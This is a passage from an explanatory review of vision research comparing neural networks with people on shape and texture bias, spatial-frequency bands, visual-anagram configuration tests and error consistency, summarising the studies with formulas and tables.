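The scoring rule also affects the comparison with people. If the most probable category always counts as the answer, however low its probability, the standard ResNet-50 keeps 36% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75%, almost the same as people. The order of the alterations doesn't change.

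Patch shuffle also adds straight lines where the squares meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the borders from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%, respectively. The lines also interrupt some contours, so this test is not a pure control. Still, the lines could account for about half of the standard network's loss at that grid size, but little of ConvNeXtV2's.

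### The choice of photographs

Burgert and colleagues chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. This makes the starting accuracy high, but such photographs may show several cues unusually clearly. A network could then lose one cue and still recognise the object from the others, so the test would underestimate its reliance on each cue. The selection also favours ResNet-50 over the other networks.

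A supplementary test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes suggests that this matters. A ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class without texture and 24% without local shape. The figure without texture was 80% in the main experiment, so removing texture reduced accuracy nearly twice as much in the supplementary test. Some of the difference may come from the harder task, since telling 120 breeds of dog apart requires more detail than recognising a dog. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

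The ranking also changes with the kind of image. Removing texture caused large losses in networks trained on satellite images, as one might expect when the classes include fields and residential areas. Networks trained on medical images often depended heavily on colour, although the results varied between datasets.

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to detect tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue, which had ten channels instead of the usual three colours. When they altered one cue at a time, changes to the channel values accounted for 79% of the total effect on the network's predictions, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. To check this result, they trained another network on images reduced to a single value per channel, with no spatial layout. Its accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower, so the suppression test had correctly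 indicated that the network could do without shape and texture.

### Are the alterations equally strong?

Comparing the drop in performance from patch shuffling with the drop from smoothing assumes that both remove similar amounts of useful information. If shuffling removes more, any observer will do worse on shuffled images than on smoothed ones, whatever features they rely on.

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this. They described each photograph by the strength of its patterns at several scales and positions, using fixed formulas rather than a trained network. They then found the combinations of these numbers that best separated the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. The separation J is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by an alteration is

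damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If blurring reduces J from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues tested many strengths of Gaussian blur and of grid distortion, which bends the image instead of cutting it up. At equal levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur. This reverses the ranking Burgert and colleagues found, and Jiang's team takes it as evidence that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

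However, the new alterations may have contributed more to the reversal than the matching did. In a pilot with one fixed setting for each alteration and no matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. Gaussian blur also damages edges more than the bilateral filter used in the main experiment by Burgert and colleagues, so some of the lost accuracy may come from damage to local shape. The damage score uses up to 512 numbers per image to separate only 800 images, so some of the original separation may be accidental.

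### Squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) objects that suppression never removes a cue completely. A smoothed image of a cat still shows some fur, and a shuffled one still shows pieces of outline, so a network may be using what is left. Burgert and colleagues also list this as a limitation.

Kayyam's case study uses much simpler images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each shows a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. Either shape or texture is enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 of these, then tested them on squares with dots and circles with stripes, on texture alone, and on shape alone. The networks were a CNN, a ViT, a CNN with fewer active units, and a multilayer perceptron, which has neither local filters nor attention.

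All the networks were almost perfect when shape and texture matched as in training. When the textures were swapped, the networks generally followed texture, and they were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cue-conflict and suppression tests agreed here. In its abstract, *Position* argues that what looks like shape bias is usually reliance on local fragments of an outline. Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data will not remove it.

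These networks learned texture more readily than shape in this experiment, but the images may have made texture easier to learn. A small circle and a small square differ mainly near the corners, while stripes and dots differ across the whole surface. Hermann and colleagues found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting shape and texture learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Kayyam's texture-only images also fill the whole background with texture, so texture covers more of the image than it did in training.

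The multilayer perceptron also did better with texture alone, even though it has no convolutional filters, so the results don't clearly point to convolution as the cause. The CNN with fewer active units used shape more than the ordinary CNN did, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two other sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing.

For large models, experiments that change the training are more informative. Modern training made ResNet-50 much less dependent on local shape, and training on stylised images greatly raised its shape bias, both without changing the architecture. Kayyam argues that such training changes a network's behaviour but not its mechanism, so the preference for texture returns on new kinds of image. Cutler and colleagues found only a small benefit from stylised training, which gives this some support. But their experiment didn't test large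 networks or increase the amount of training data, so it can't show that more data wouldn't help.

The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without global shape, which fits Kayyam's view that CNNs depend on local information. Much of the dispute is about whether a short piece of contour counts as shape.

### Filtering by spatial frequency

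Sorting an image's information by scale avoids having to decide what counts as shape or texture. Any image is a sum of striped patterns called gratings, which differ in stripe width, direction, strength and position. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. In an image 224 pixels wide, the highest frequency along a row is 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least two pixels.

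To filter an image, a program first calculates the strength and position of every grating, using an operation called the Fourier transform. It then multiplies each strength by a number M(f) between 0 and 1, which depends on the frequency f, and adds the gratings back together. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and a band-pass filter keeps a range between two limits. For a 224-pixel image, Gaussian blur with a width of σ pixels is a low-pass filter with

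M(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f² / 224²)

With σ = 2, the blur keeps 73% of a grating's strength at 14 cycles per image, 29% at 28 cycles and less than 1% at 56. It weakens outlines as well as fur because sharp contours contain both high and low frequencies.

Filtering can change a network's answers without retraining. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images they gave to a large version of CLIP. Its shape bias was 60% on sharp images and rose steadily with the amount of blur. The network already had the information it needed to choose the shape, but fine detail often outweighed that information in sharp images.

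Wolff and colleagues suggest this explains Imagen's near-perfect shape bias, since Imagen shrinks each image before classifying it. Shrinking or blurring the images given to CLIP could account for the same increase in shape bias, even though CLIP doesn't generate images. Moderate blur also made CLIP's mistakes more like people's.

One possible reason is that people see fine detail poorly at a glance. Wolff and colleagues compared the blur with published measurements of how much contrast people need to see gratings of different frequencies. For images shown for 200 milliseconds, the blur that gave the best match with people's mistakes was also close to the filtering done by human vision.

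### Finding the band an observer needs

Critical-band masking adds noise to one frequency band of an image at a time, leaving the image's own frequencies in place. If noise in a band stops someone recognising objects, they depend on information in that band. Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing, and Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli later used it to study how people recognise letters.

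Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs from the 16 standard categories:

1. They converted each photograph to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 20%, so that adding strong noise would not push pixels past black or white.
2. They filtered random noise into seven bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest.
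3. They added noise from one band at a time, at one of four strengths, and recorded how often people and networks named the object correctly.
4. For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. The weaker this noise, the more sensitive the observer was to that band.
5. They fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities.

If x is the position of a band in octaves, the curve is

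sensitivity(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here A is the height of the peak, μ is its position, and σ is the spread of the curve (not the width of a blur). The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. It equals 2σ√(ln 4), or about 2.35σ.

The 14 participants, who had unlimited time to answer, had an average bandwidth of 1.00 octave, covering roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The 76 networks had bandwidths from 2.30 octaves for a ViT to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The highest frequency in the band was twice the lowest for people, about five times for the ViT and 63 times for the ResNet-50. Noise too coarse or too fine to affect people still disrupted the networks.

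The human figure is less precise than it looks, because a curve one octave wide depends mostly on the results from two of the seven bands. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results in people. In the study by Wolff and colleagues, the blur that best matched people's mistakes had a σ of 2.5 pixels, which removes about 85% of a grating's strength at 28 cycles per image and almost everything at 56. The range between those two frequencies covers most of the band people seemed to need in the masking experiment. Differences in viewing time may explain part of this, since human vision favours lower frequencies when an image appears only briefly.

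Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and bandwidth, peak position and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. The networks also differed in architecture and training, so this doesn't show that a narrower band causes a higher shape bias.

The gap in bandwidth has since closed for some models. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to more than 1,200 models in *VFA*. Larger models tended to have narrower bands, as did models trained on ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Several models had bands close to the human width, and one version of BEiT-V2, a ViT whose training draws on CLIP, matched the human curve. Across all the models, accuracy on distorted and unusual images correlated more strongly with bandwidth (−0.40) than with shape bias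 (0.13), but neither correlation was strong.

### Frequency reliance and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's band grew wider as adversarial training made the network more resistant to adversarial perturbations. This is evidence against their suggestion that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the frequencies a network uses changes its resistance to adversarial perturbations. They started with networks they had previously trained to classify images while also matching activity in the human brain, which had made the networks more resistant. To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, they computed adversarial perturbations against it and measured how the perturbations' energy was spread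 across frequencies. A perturbation has a limited size, so the search for one should concentrate its energy at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive.

Across these networks and several controls, resistance had an almost perfect rank correlation (0.98) with reliance on the human band of 28 to 56 cycles per image. It also rose with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and fell with reliance on frequencies above 56 (−0.81). From these correlations alone, reliance on the human band looks like a good explanation for the extra resistance.

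The researchers then trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the positions of the gratings outside the chosen band but kept their strengths, which destroyed the recognisable structure at those frequencies. They left the test images unaltered. Measurements of adversarial perturbations confirmed that the training had shifted the networks' reliance to the chosen bands.

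Training networks to use the human band made them less resistant to adversarial perturbations, and using more altered images reduced their resistance further. Training them to use low frequencies improved resistance modestly at most, even though it changed which frequencies they relied on much more than training on brain activity had. Networks trained to use both the human band and very low frequencies were also less resistant than ordinarily trained networks. The strong correlation therefore didn't mean that relying on the human band protected the networks.

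In another test, the researchers scrambled only the chosen band. Scrambling the human band during training reduced resistance, but scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. All these networks were ResNet-18s, which are smaller than ResNet-50, and were trained on only 50 ImageNet classes. Larger models might respond differently. The experiments also changed frequency reliance only through the training images, so a network with frequency limits built into its architecture could behave differently.

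## Do networks notice how the parts of an object are arranged?

An object's configuration is the arrangement of its parts, such as the position of a cat's ear on top of the head and beside the other ear, while the pointed edge of the ear is local shape. Shuffling the squares of a photograph disturbs the configuration but can't show whether an observer notices it. In the test by Burgert and colleagues, people still recognised nearly all the photographs with large shuffled squares, although they could surely see that the animals were in pieces. One intact ear may be enough to identify a cat, so a test of configuration needs images of objects that can't be identified from their parts alone.

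### Earlier tests

BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, showed how well a network can do without configuration. A BagNet gives each small patch of an image its own class scores and then averages them over all N patches:

score(cat) = (1/N) Σ_k score(cat, patch k)

A BagNet classifies an image by averaging the evidence from small patches. The average is the same whatever order the patches are in, so the result doesn't depend on where each patch was. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet still classifies about 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

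Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks on feature-scrambled images. To make one, an algorithm starts from noise and adjusts it until its Gram matrices, the texture summary also used in style transfer, match those of a photograph. If the photograph shows a cat, the new image has fur, eyes and whiskers scattered across it. VGG-16 still classified most of these images correctly.

Other tests used silhouettes. In one of their 2018 experiments, Baker and colleagues broke up the silhouettes' overall shape but kept short stretches of contour intact. This reduced people's accuracy to 28%, while the network mostly gave the same labels as before. When the researchers made the contours jagged instead, people had no difficulty but the network failed. In a 2022 follow-up, Nicholas Baker and James Elder flipped the lower half of animal silhouettes from left to right and rejoined it to the upper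 half. This reduced people's accuracy but not the networks', even for networks with more brain-like designs.

The flip has little effect on a symmetrical animal, though, and a silhouette hides the features inside the outline. A network might also have encoded the odd arrangement but still recognized the bear from its intact upper half.

### Two animals from the same pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of images that differ only in how their pieces are arranged. Each pair uses the same 16 square pieces, which form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant.

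They adapted a method by Daniel Geng, Inbum Park and Andrew Owens that uses a diffusion model. Starting from random noise, the model repeatedly estimates the noise ε in the current image z and removes some of it, guided by a written description. To make an anagram, the program obtains two estimates. The first treats z as a painting of a wolf. For the second, the program cuts z into a 4 by 4 grid, rearranges the pieces in a fixed random order Π, and has the model treat the result as a painting of an elephant. It then moves the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places, an operation written Π⁻¹, and adds the two estimates:

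ε = ε(z, wolf) + Π⁻¹[ε(Π(z), elephant)]

Removing this combined noise makes the image a little more wolf-like with its pieces in one order and a little more elephant-like with them in the other. Over many steps, each piece comes to fit both animals, so the same dark shape might be part of a muzzle in one and part of a leg in the other. The first round of diffusion produces a 64-by-64-pixel image, and a second enlarges it to 256 by 256. All the descriptions specify simple black paint on a grey background, so that no piece contains fur or skin that would identify an animal.

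The nine categories are bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The main set has 72 pairs of images. A model earns a point for a pair only if it names both animals, and the configural shape score (CSS) is the share of the N pairs for which it does:

CSS = (1/N) Σ_i [both images of pair i named correctly]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A model that guessed at random would name both animals correctly in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of pairs, or 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72. A model that ignored arrangement completely would give both images in a pair the same label, so it would never get a pair right, though it could name up to half of the individual images correctly.

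Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture. The test has a small flaw, which is that the networks receive only the central 224 by 224 pixels of each image, so the outer pieces are trimmed. Different pieces are on the outside in each arrangement, so the two images no longer have exactly the same content.

### How 86 models scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, from AlexNet to large vision-language models. Six of them show the range:

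| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs named correctly, out of 72 | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 4 | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.35% | 17 | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 44 | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96% | 56 | 77.78% |

ResNet-50 named 12 pairs correctly (16.67%). The highest scores came from DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels, and from vision-language models such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP.

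The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP version are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. With only 72 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap. The researchers later made 1,440 pairs and retested all the models. The new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

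The cause of the gap is harder to identify. SigLIP trained on images with captions, which probably included many paintings, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. SigLIP also matched each image to written category names, while the supervised ViT used its 1,000 ImageNet labels, which the researchers grouped into the nine animals. Doshi and colleagues address the concern about unfamiliar images by saying that even low-scoring models could name individual anagram images. But a point requires two correct answers, so ordinary mistakes lower the score sharply. A model that named 70% of individual images correctly, with its mistakes spread at random, would score only 49%.

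The best models came close to the human score. People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, then saw 500 milliseconds of visual noise, and then chose among nine icons. They viewed each image for almost four times as long as in the standard experiment, so feedback in the brain had more time to contribute. Doshi and colleagues describe the human result as an approximate baseline from a small experiment.

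### Higher shape bias without better configuration

Three kinds of training that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the CSS. They were training on stylised images, adversarial training, and sparsity, which keeps only the most active units in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With adversarial training, for example, shape bias rose as the perturbations used in training got larger, while the CSS stayed about the same.

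Instead of the ordinary shape-bias ratio, the researchers used a version that also takes account of how often the network named the shape across all images:

corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × share of images matched to shape)

A network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a corrected shape bias of only 25%, while one that matches the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% still scores 80%. Even with this correction, shape bias accounted for only 41% of the variation in CSS across the models.

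Kim and colleagues found that training on both stylised and ordinary images made ResNet-50 better at recognising contour drawings. If such training doesn't help with anagrams, the network may have learned to use pieces of contour without learning how they fit together. Maps of which pixels most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images support this, since they often highlighted small fragments instead of the whole object.

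One objection to cue-conflict images is that they favour texture because it also fills the background. Doshi and colleagues removed the background texture and tested the networks again. This change raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as stylised training would have.

### Could the borders give the answer away?

Rearranging the pieces creates new details where they meet. Two dark half-circles might form an eye in one arrangement and be far apart in the other. A network could then tell the animals apart using only the details at these borders, not the overall arrangement.

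BagNets served as the control because they can detect borders but can't relate distant parts. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, so about three-quarters of possible 33-pixel patches cross at least one border. The BagNet with patches of that size still recognised only four pairs, so small details at the borders are probably not enough.

The control would be more convincing if BagNets were known to recognise paintings of this kind when the parts are not shared between two animals. It also doesn't rule out that a network recognises a face spanning two neighbouring pieces, a region too large for a BagNet but much smaller than the whole animal. Such a network would be using configuration, but only within part of the object.

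### How distant parts influence each other

Experimenters can restrict a ViT's attention to stop patches from exchanging information over chosen distances. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. They altered one layer at a time without retraining the network. In one condition, each patch could use information only from patches up to one or two steps away, counting horizontal and vertical steps. In the other, it could use information only from patches farther away.

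Letting patches attend only to nearby patches sharply reduced the CSS, especially when the altered layer was in the middle of the network, while letting them attend only to distant patches changed it little. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a much lower CSS, depended less on distant patches. The middle layers again mattered most when the researchers restricted attention in many layers at once, in all four sizes of DINOv2.

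Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient for recognising the anagrams, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. When a patch can attend only to patches within two steps, it has access to at most 13 of the 256 patches, while the opposite condition removes at most those 13. Some of the difference between the two conditions' results may come from how much information was lost, regardless of distance. Removing equal numbers of near and distant patches would separate the two explanations. Two steps also cover only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so some of the "long-range" attention was within a single piece. When one layer was limited to distant attention, the other layers could still combine nearby patches.

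How a ViT represents position also seems to matter. Attention alone doesn't use patch positions, so the network needs extra numbers to encode them. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate set of numbers for each location. Other versions encode the displacement between two patches, which is the same for a cat's ear and the eye below it wherever the cat appears. A common method, rotary encoding, rotates a patch's numbers by an angle proportional to its position, so the comparison between patches at positions m and n depends on m − n.

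| Position encoding in a supervised ViT-B/16 | CSS |
|---|---|
| Learned for each location | 23.61% |
| Relative | 38.89% |
| Rotary | 51.38% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.61% |
| Mixed rotary plus location | 52.77% |

If these networks were otherwise trained alike, the position encoding alone more than doubled the score. In that case, a moderately high CSS probably doesn't require language or training without labels.

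### From pieces to animals

The attention experiment works only for transformers. To include CNNs, the researchers compared the activations that different images produced at each layer. They used 60 pairs of each of three kinds: different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces. They then calculated the influence of the pieces:

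piece influence = similarity(same pieces, different animals) − similarity(different pieces, different animals)

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, images made from the same pieces had the most similar activations. Just past the middle of the network, two images of wolves began to have more similar activations than an image of a wolf and one of an elephant, and by the last layers, shared pieces no longer affected the similarity. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected the similarity more than the animal did in every layer.

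Across all the models, a higher CSS was correlated with less influence from the pieces in the last layer (−0.70) and more influence from the animal category (0.80). This is partly expected, because a network that classifies both animals correctly has to separate them somewhere before its output. But the same pattern appeared among the DINOv2 models (−0.86 and 0.94), whose main training used no category labels.

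Doshi and colleagues suggest that training objectives explain why DINOv2 does well. During training, one copy of the network receives a small crop of a photograph and has to match the output of another copy that receives a larger view. This rewards the network for working out what a part belongs to. Training on captions may have a similar effect, because captions describe whole scenes. These explanations come from comparing finished models that also differ in size and training data, so testing them requires an experiment that changes only the objective.

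The researchers list other limits. The diffusion model may produce only some of the possible arrangements of parts, and the black-paint style is unlike most training images. The test also concerns whole objects, so it doesn't show whether a network can identify the separate parts and combine them in new ways.

A later study found a clearer gap between networks and people. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks on 240 altered images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, some showed only a surface pattern such as fur, and others were filled with many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people on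 the silhouettes.

This is consistent with the high anagram scores. An anagram can contain inner details, such as painted eyes and ears, that a silhouette lacks. A network may be able to relate these details to one another and still be poor at recognising an outline alone.

### Texture-like responses in the human brain

People can see different things in the same visual elements depending on how they are arranged. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used anagrams, which are pictures whose interpretation changes when they are turned. This let them study how people see something as alive without the differences in simpler visual features that usually separate living things from nonliving ones.

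Parts of the human visual system respond to objects much as they do to textures. Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner tested this in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022) by showing people a photograph alongside two scrambled versions, which had matching features in different arrangements. People easily picked the photograph as the odd one out. The researchers also used functional MRI to record responses in category-selective cortex, the regions that respond more strongly to some kinds of object than to others. A model that chose the odd one out from those responses could not identify the photograph, and neither could models based on the activations of CNNs trained on ImageNet.

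Noise in the brain recordings doesn't explain the failure, because the same responses could predict how people sorted images into categories. Jagadeesh and Gardner distinguished natural arrangements from scrambled ones better when they weighted the responses differently for each image. The regions therefore encoded information about arrangement, but this information had little effect on the overall pattern of activity. Later stages of the brain may extract it.

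Texture-like activations in a CNN may resemble activity in one part of the human visual system, even if the CNN's answers are unlike a person's. The important difference could be in how later stages use those activations.

Whether a network notices how an object's parts are arranged also affects how researchers interpret its ability to predict brain activity. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from 57 people for *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024). A network's activations for texture-scrambled images predicted people's responses to the original images as well as its activations for the originals did. The network therefore did not need to represent the objects' natural arrangement to predict those responses.

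*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) likewise attributes the match between networks and human visual processing to texture-like representations. It notes that improving a network's object recognition doesn't reliably improve its predictions of brain activity. Mineault (2026) reports in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that networks explain only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in high-level visual cortex, roughly the same as ten years ago.

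## Do networks and people fail on the same images?

A person and a network may each name 80 out of 100 animal pictures correctly but fail on different ones. The person might fail when the outline is hidden, and the network when the fur is out of focus. Because their accuracy is the same, only comparing their errors image by image can reveal this difference.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this kind of comparison to neural networks. They took the idea from David Green, who argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus. Green also expected accuracy to become a poor way to judge such theories once they were good enough.

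This comparison needs images that are hard enough to cause errors, but not so hard that the answers are just guesses. Ordinary photographs are of little use because people and networks make so few mistakes on them. In the 2020 study, both were right about 96% of the time on ImageNet photographs.

### Making photographs gradually harder

Experimenters produce such images by distorting photographs in steps. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues used twelve distortions, most at seven or eight strengths. They lowered the contrast to as little as 1%, blurred the image, removed its low frequencies, or added random noise to every pixel. Phase scrambling shifts the gratings that make up an image by random amounts, so objects gradually dissolve. Three other distortions, called eidolons, jumble the image locally.

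The researchers collected 82,880 human answers and compared them with those of VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people were more accurate on all the other distortions. As the images got worse, the networks also limited their answers to a few categories. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle when the noise was strong, while people still used all 16 categories about equally often.

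A ResNet-50 trained on one kind of distortion was far more accurate than people on that distortion but often failed on others. A network trained on eight kinds of image at once, including one type of noise, was highly accurate on all eight. But on a type of noise left out of its training, it got only 11% to 14% of images right. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got over 70%.

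By 2021, larger training sets had closed much of the accuracy gap between networks and people. In the earlier experiments, different people had seen different images, so errors couldn't be compared image by image. Geirhos and colleagues collected new human data that year to fix this. Their public benchmark, modelvshuman, has 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of images. Twelve sets use distortions like those above, and the other five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylised photographs. The most accurate of the 52 models was Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images. It averaged 83%, well above people, while ResNet-50 averaged 56%.

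### Counting shared errors

Error consistency measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies predict. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If their accuracies are p_A and p_B and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

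Two observers who are each 80% accurate have an expected agreement by chance of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose that out of 100 images, both are right on 72, both are wrong on 12, and each fails alone on 8. Their observed agreement is 0.84, so their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

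*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the number, for two equally accurate observers, as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. Copying half the answers in the example gives an agreement of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84, as before.

The score is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If a network is right on 95% of images and a person on 60%, they must disagree on at least 35% of them. Even if the person also failed on every image that the network got wrong, their error consistency would be only 0.15. If one observer is always right and the other is not, the score is 0. If both are always right, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

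### Networks agree mostly with other networks

The 2020 study found that CNNs made errors much like one another's but unlike people's. On cue-conflict images, the average error consistency was 0.33 between two people, 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.08 between the older AlexNet and people. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, had been described as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Its error consistency was 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50.

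Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks share errors because they share training data, and so learn the same shortcuts. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks:

| Error consistency with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
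| Small ViT, same training data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Changing the training data altered the errors more than changing the architecture did, though only slightly more for silhouettes. BagNet's errors differed more from ResNet-50's than the ViT's did, though only slightly more for cue-conflict images.

Across all 17 sets, CLIP made the most human-like errors, with an average error consistency of 0.28, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50. Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet but had about the same error consistency, only 0.17. The researchers could not fully explain CLIP's lead. The amount of data alone was probably not the reason, since Noisy Student was trained on nearly as much. Training a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP didn't help, and a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly.

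The averages combine two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, where people were more accurate than models, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On sketches, a few models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. On the other twelve sets, where many models were more accurate than people, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like. The formula may account for part of this difference, because the maximum possible score rises as a less accurate model approaches human accuracy and falls as a model moves further above it.

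In 2023, Jaini and colleagues found that the image generator Imagen made the most human-like errors so far on these 17 sets, although its errors still differed substantially from people's. Wolff and colleagues have since brought CLIP's errors closer to people's by blurring its input.

The older distortions are also becoming a weaker test, because models trained on images from the web have probably seen many noisy or faded pictures. *LAION-C* therefore introduced new distortions. Recent models scored about equally well on ImageNet-C, an older collection of distorted photographs, but their scores on the new images varied widely.

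### When both are wrong

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* with two systems of almost equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes them for books. Most people would find the confusion with cats easier to understand.

They proposed a second measure, misclassification agreement, which uses only the images that both observers get wrong. Here agreement means giving the same wrong label:

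misclassification agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected value depends on how often each observer gives each label on those images. In the earlier example, both observers were wrong on 12 images. If they gave the same wrong label on six of them, and would match 10% of the time by chance, their misclassification agreement is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.44.

On strongly distorted images, many pairs of observers failed on the same pictures (high error consistency) but gave different wrong answers (low misclassification agreement). On easier images, some pairs showed the reverse. Overall, the most similar pairs consisted of two models, and the least similar consisted of a person and a model.

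### How many errors are enough?

Both measures are unstable when there are few errors. Suppose two observers each get 96 out of 100 images right. If they have no errors in common, their error consistency is −0.04. With one shared error it is 0.22, and with two it is 0.48. Misclassification agreement uses even less data, because it discards every image that either observer got right. In the example with 12 shared errors, one more matching label would raise it from 0.44 to 0.54.

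Klein and colleagues measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from an experiment's results, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original, then recalculated the score. They did this thousands of times to see how much the score varied. In simulations with 400 images, the range that contained 95% of the scores was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the reported gap between people and models. Single conditions in modelvshuman have only 160 to 640 images.

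The benchmark's averages are more reliable because they combine many conditions. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed them, people still agreed with one another more than with any model. But every model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models could be due to chance. The researchers recommend using at least 1,000 images per observer and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%.

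### Sorting distortions by how hard people find them

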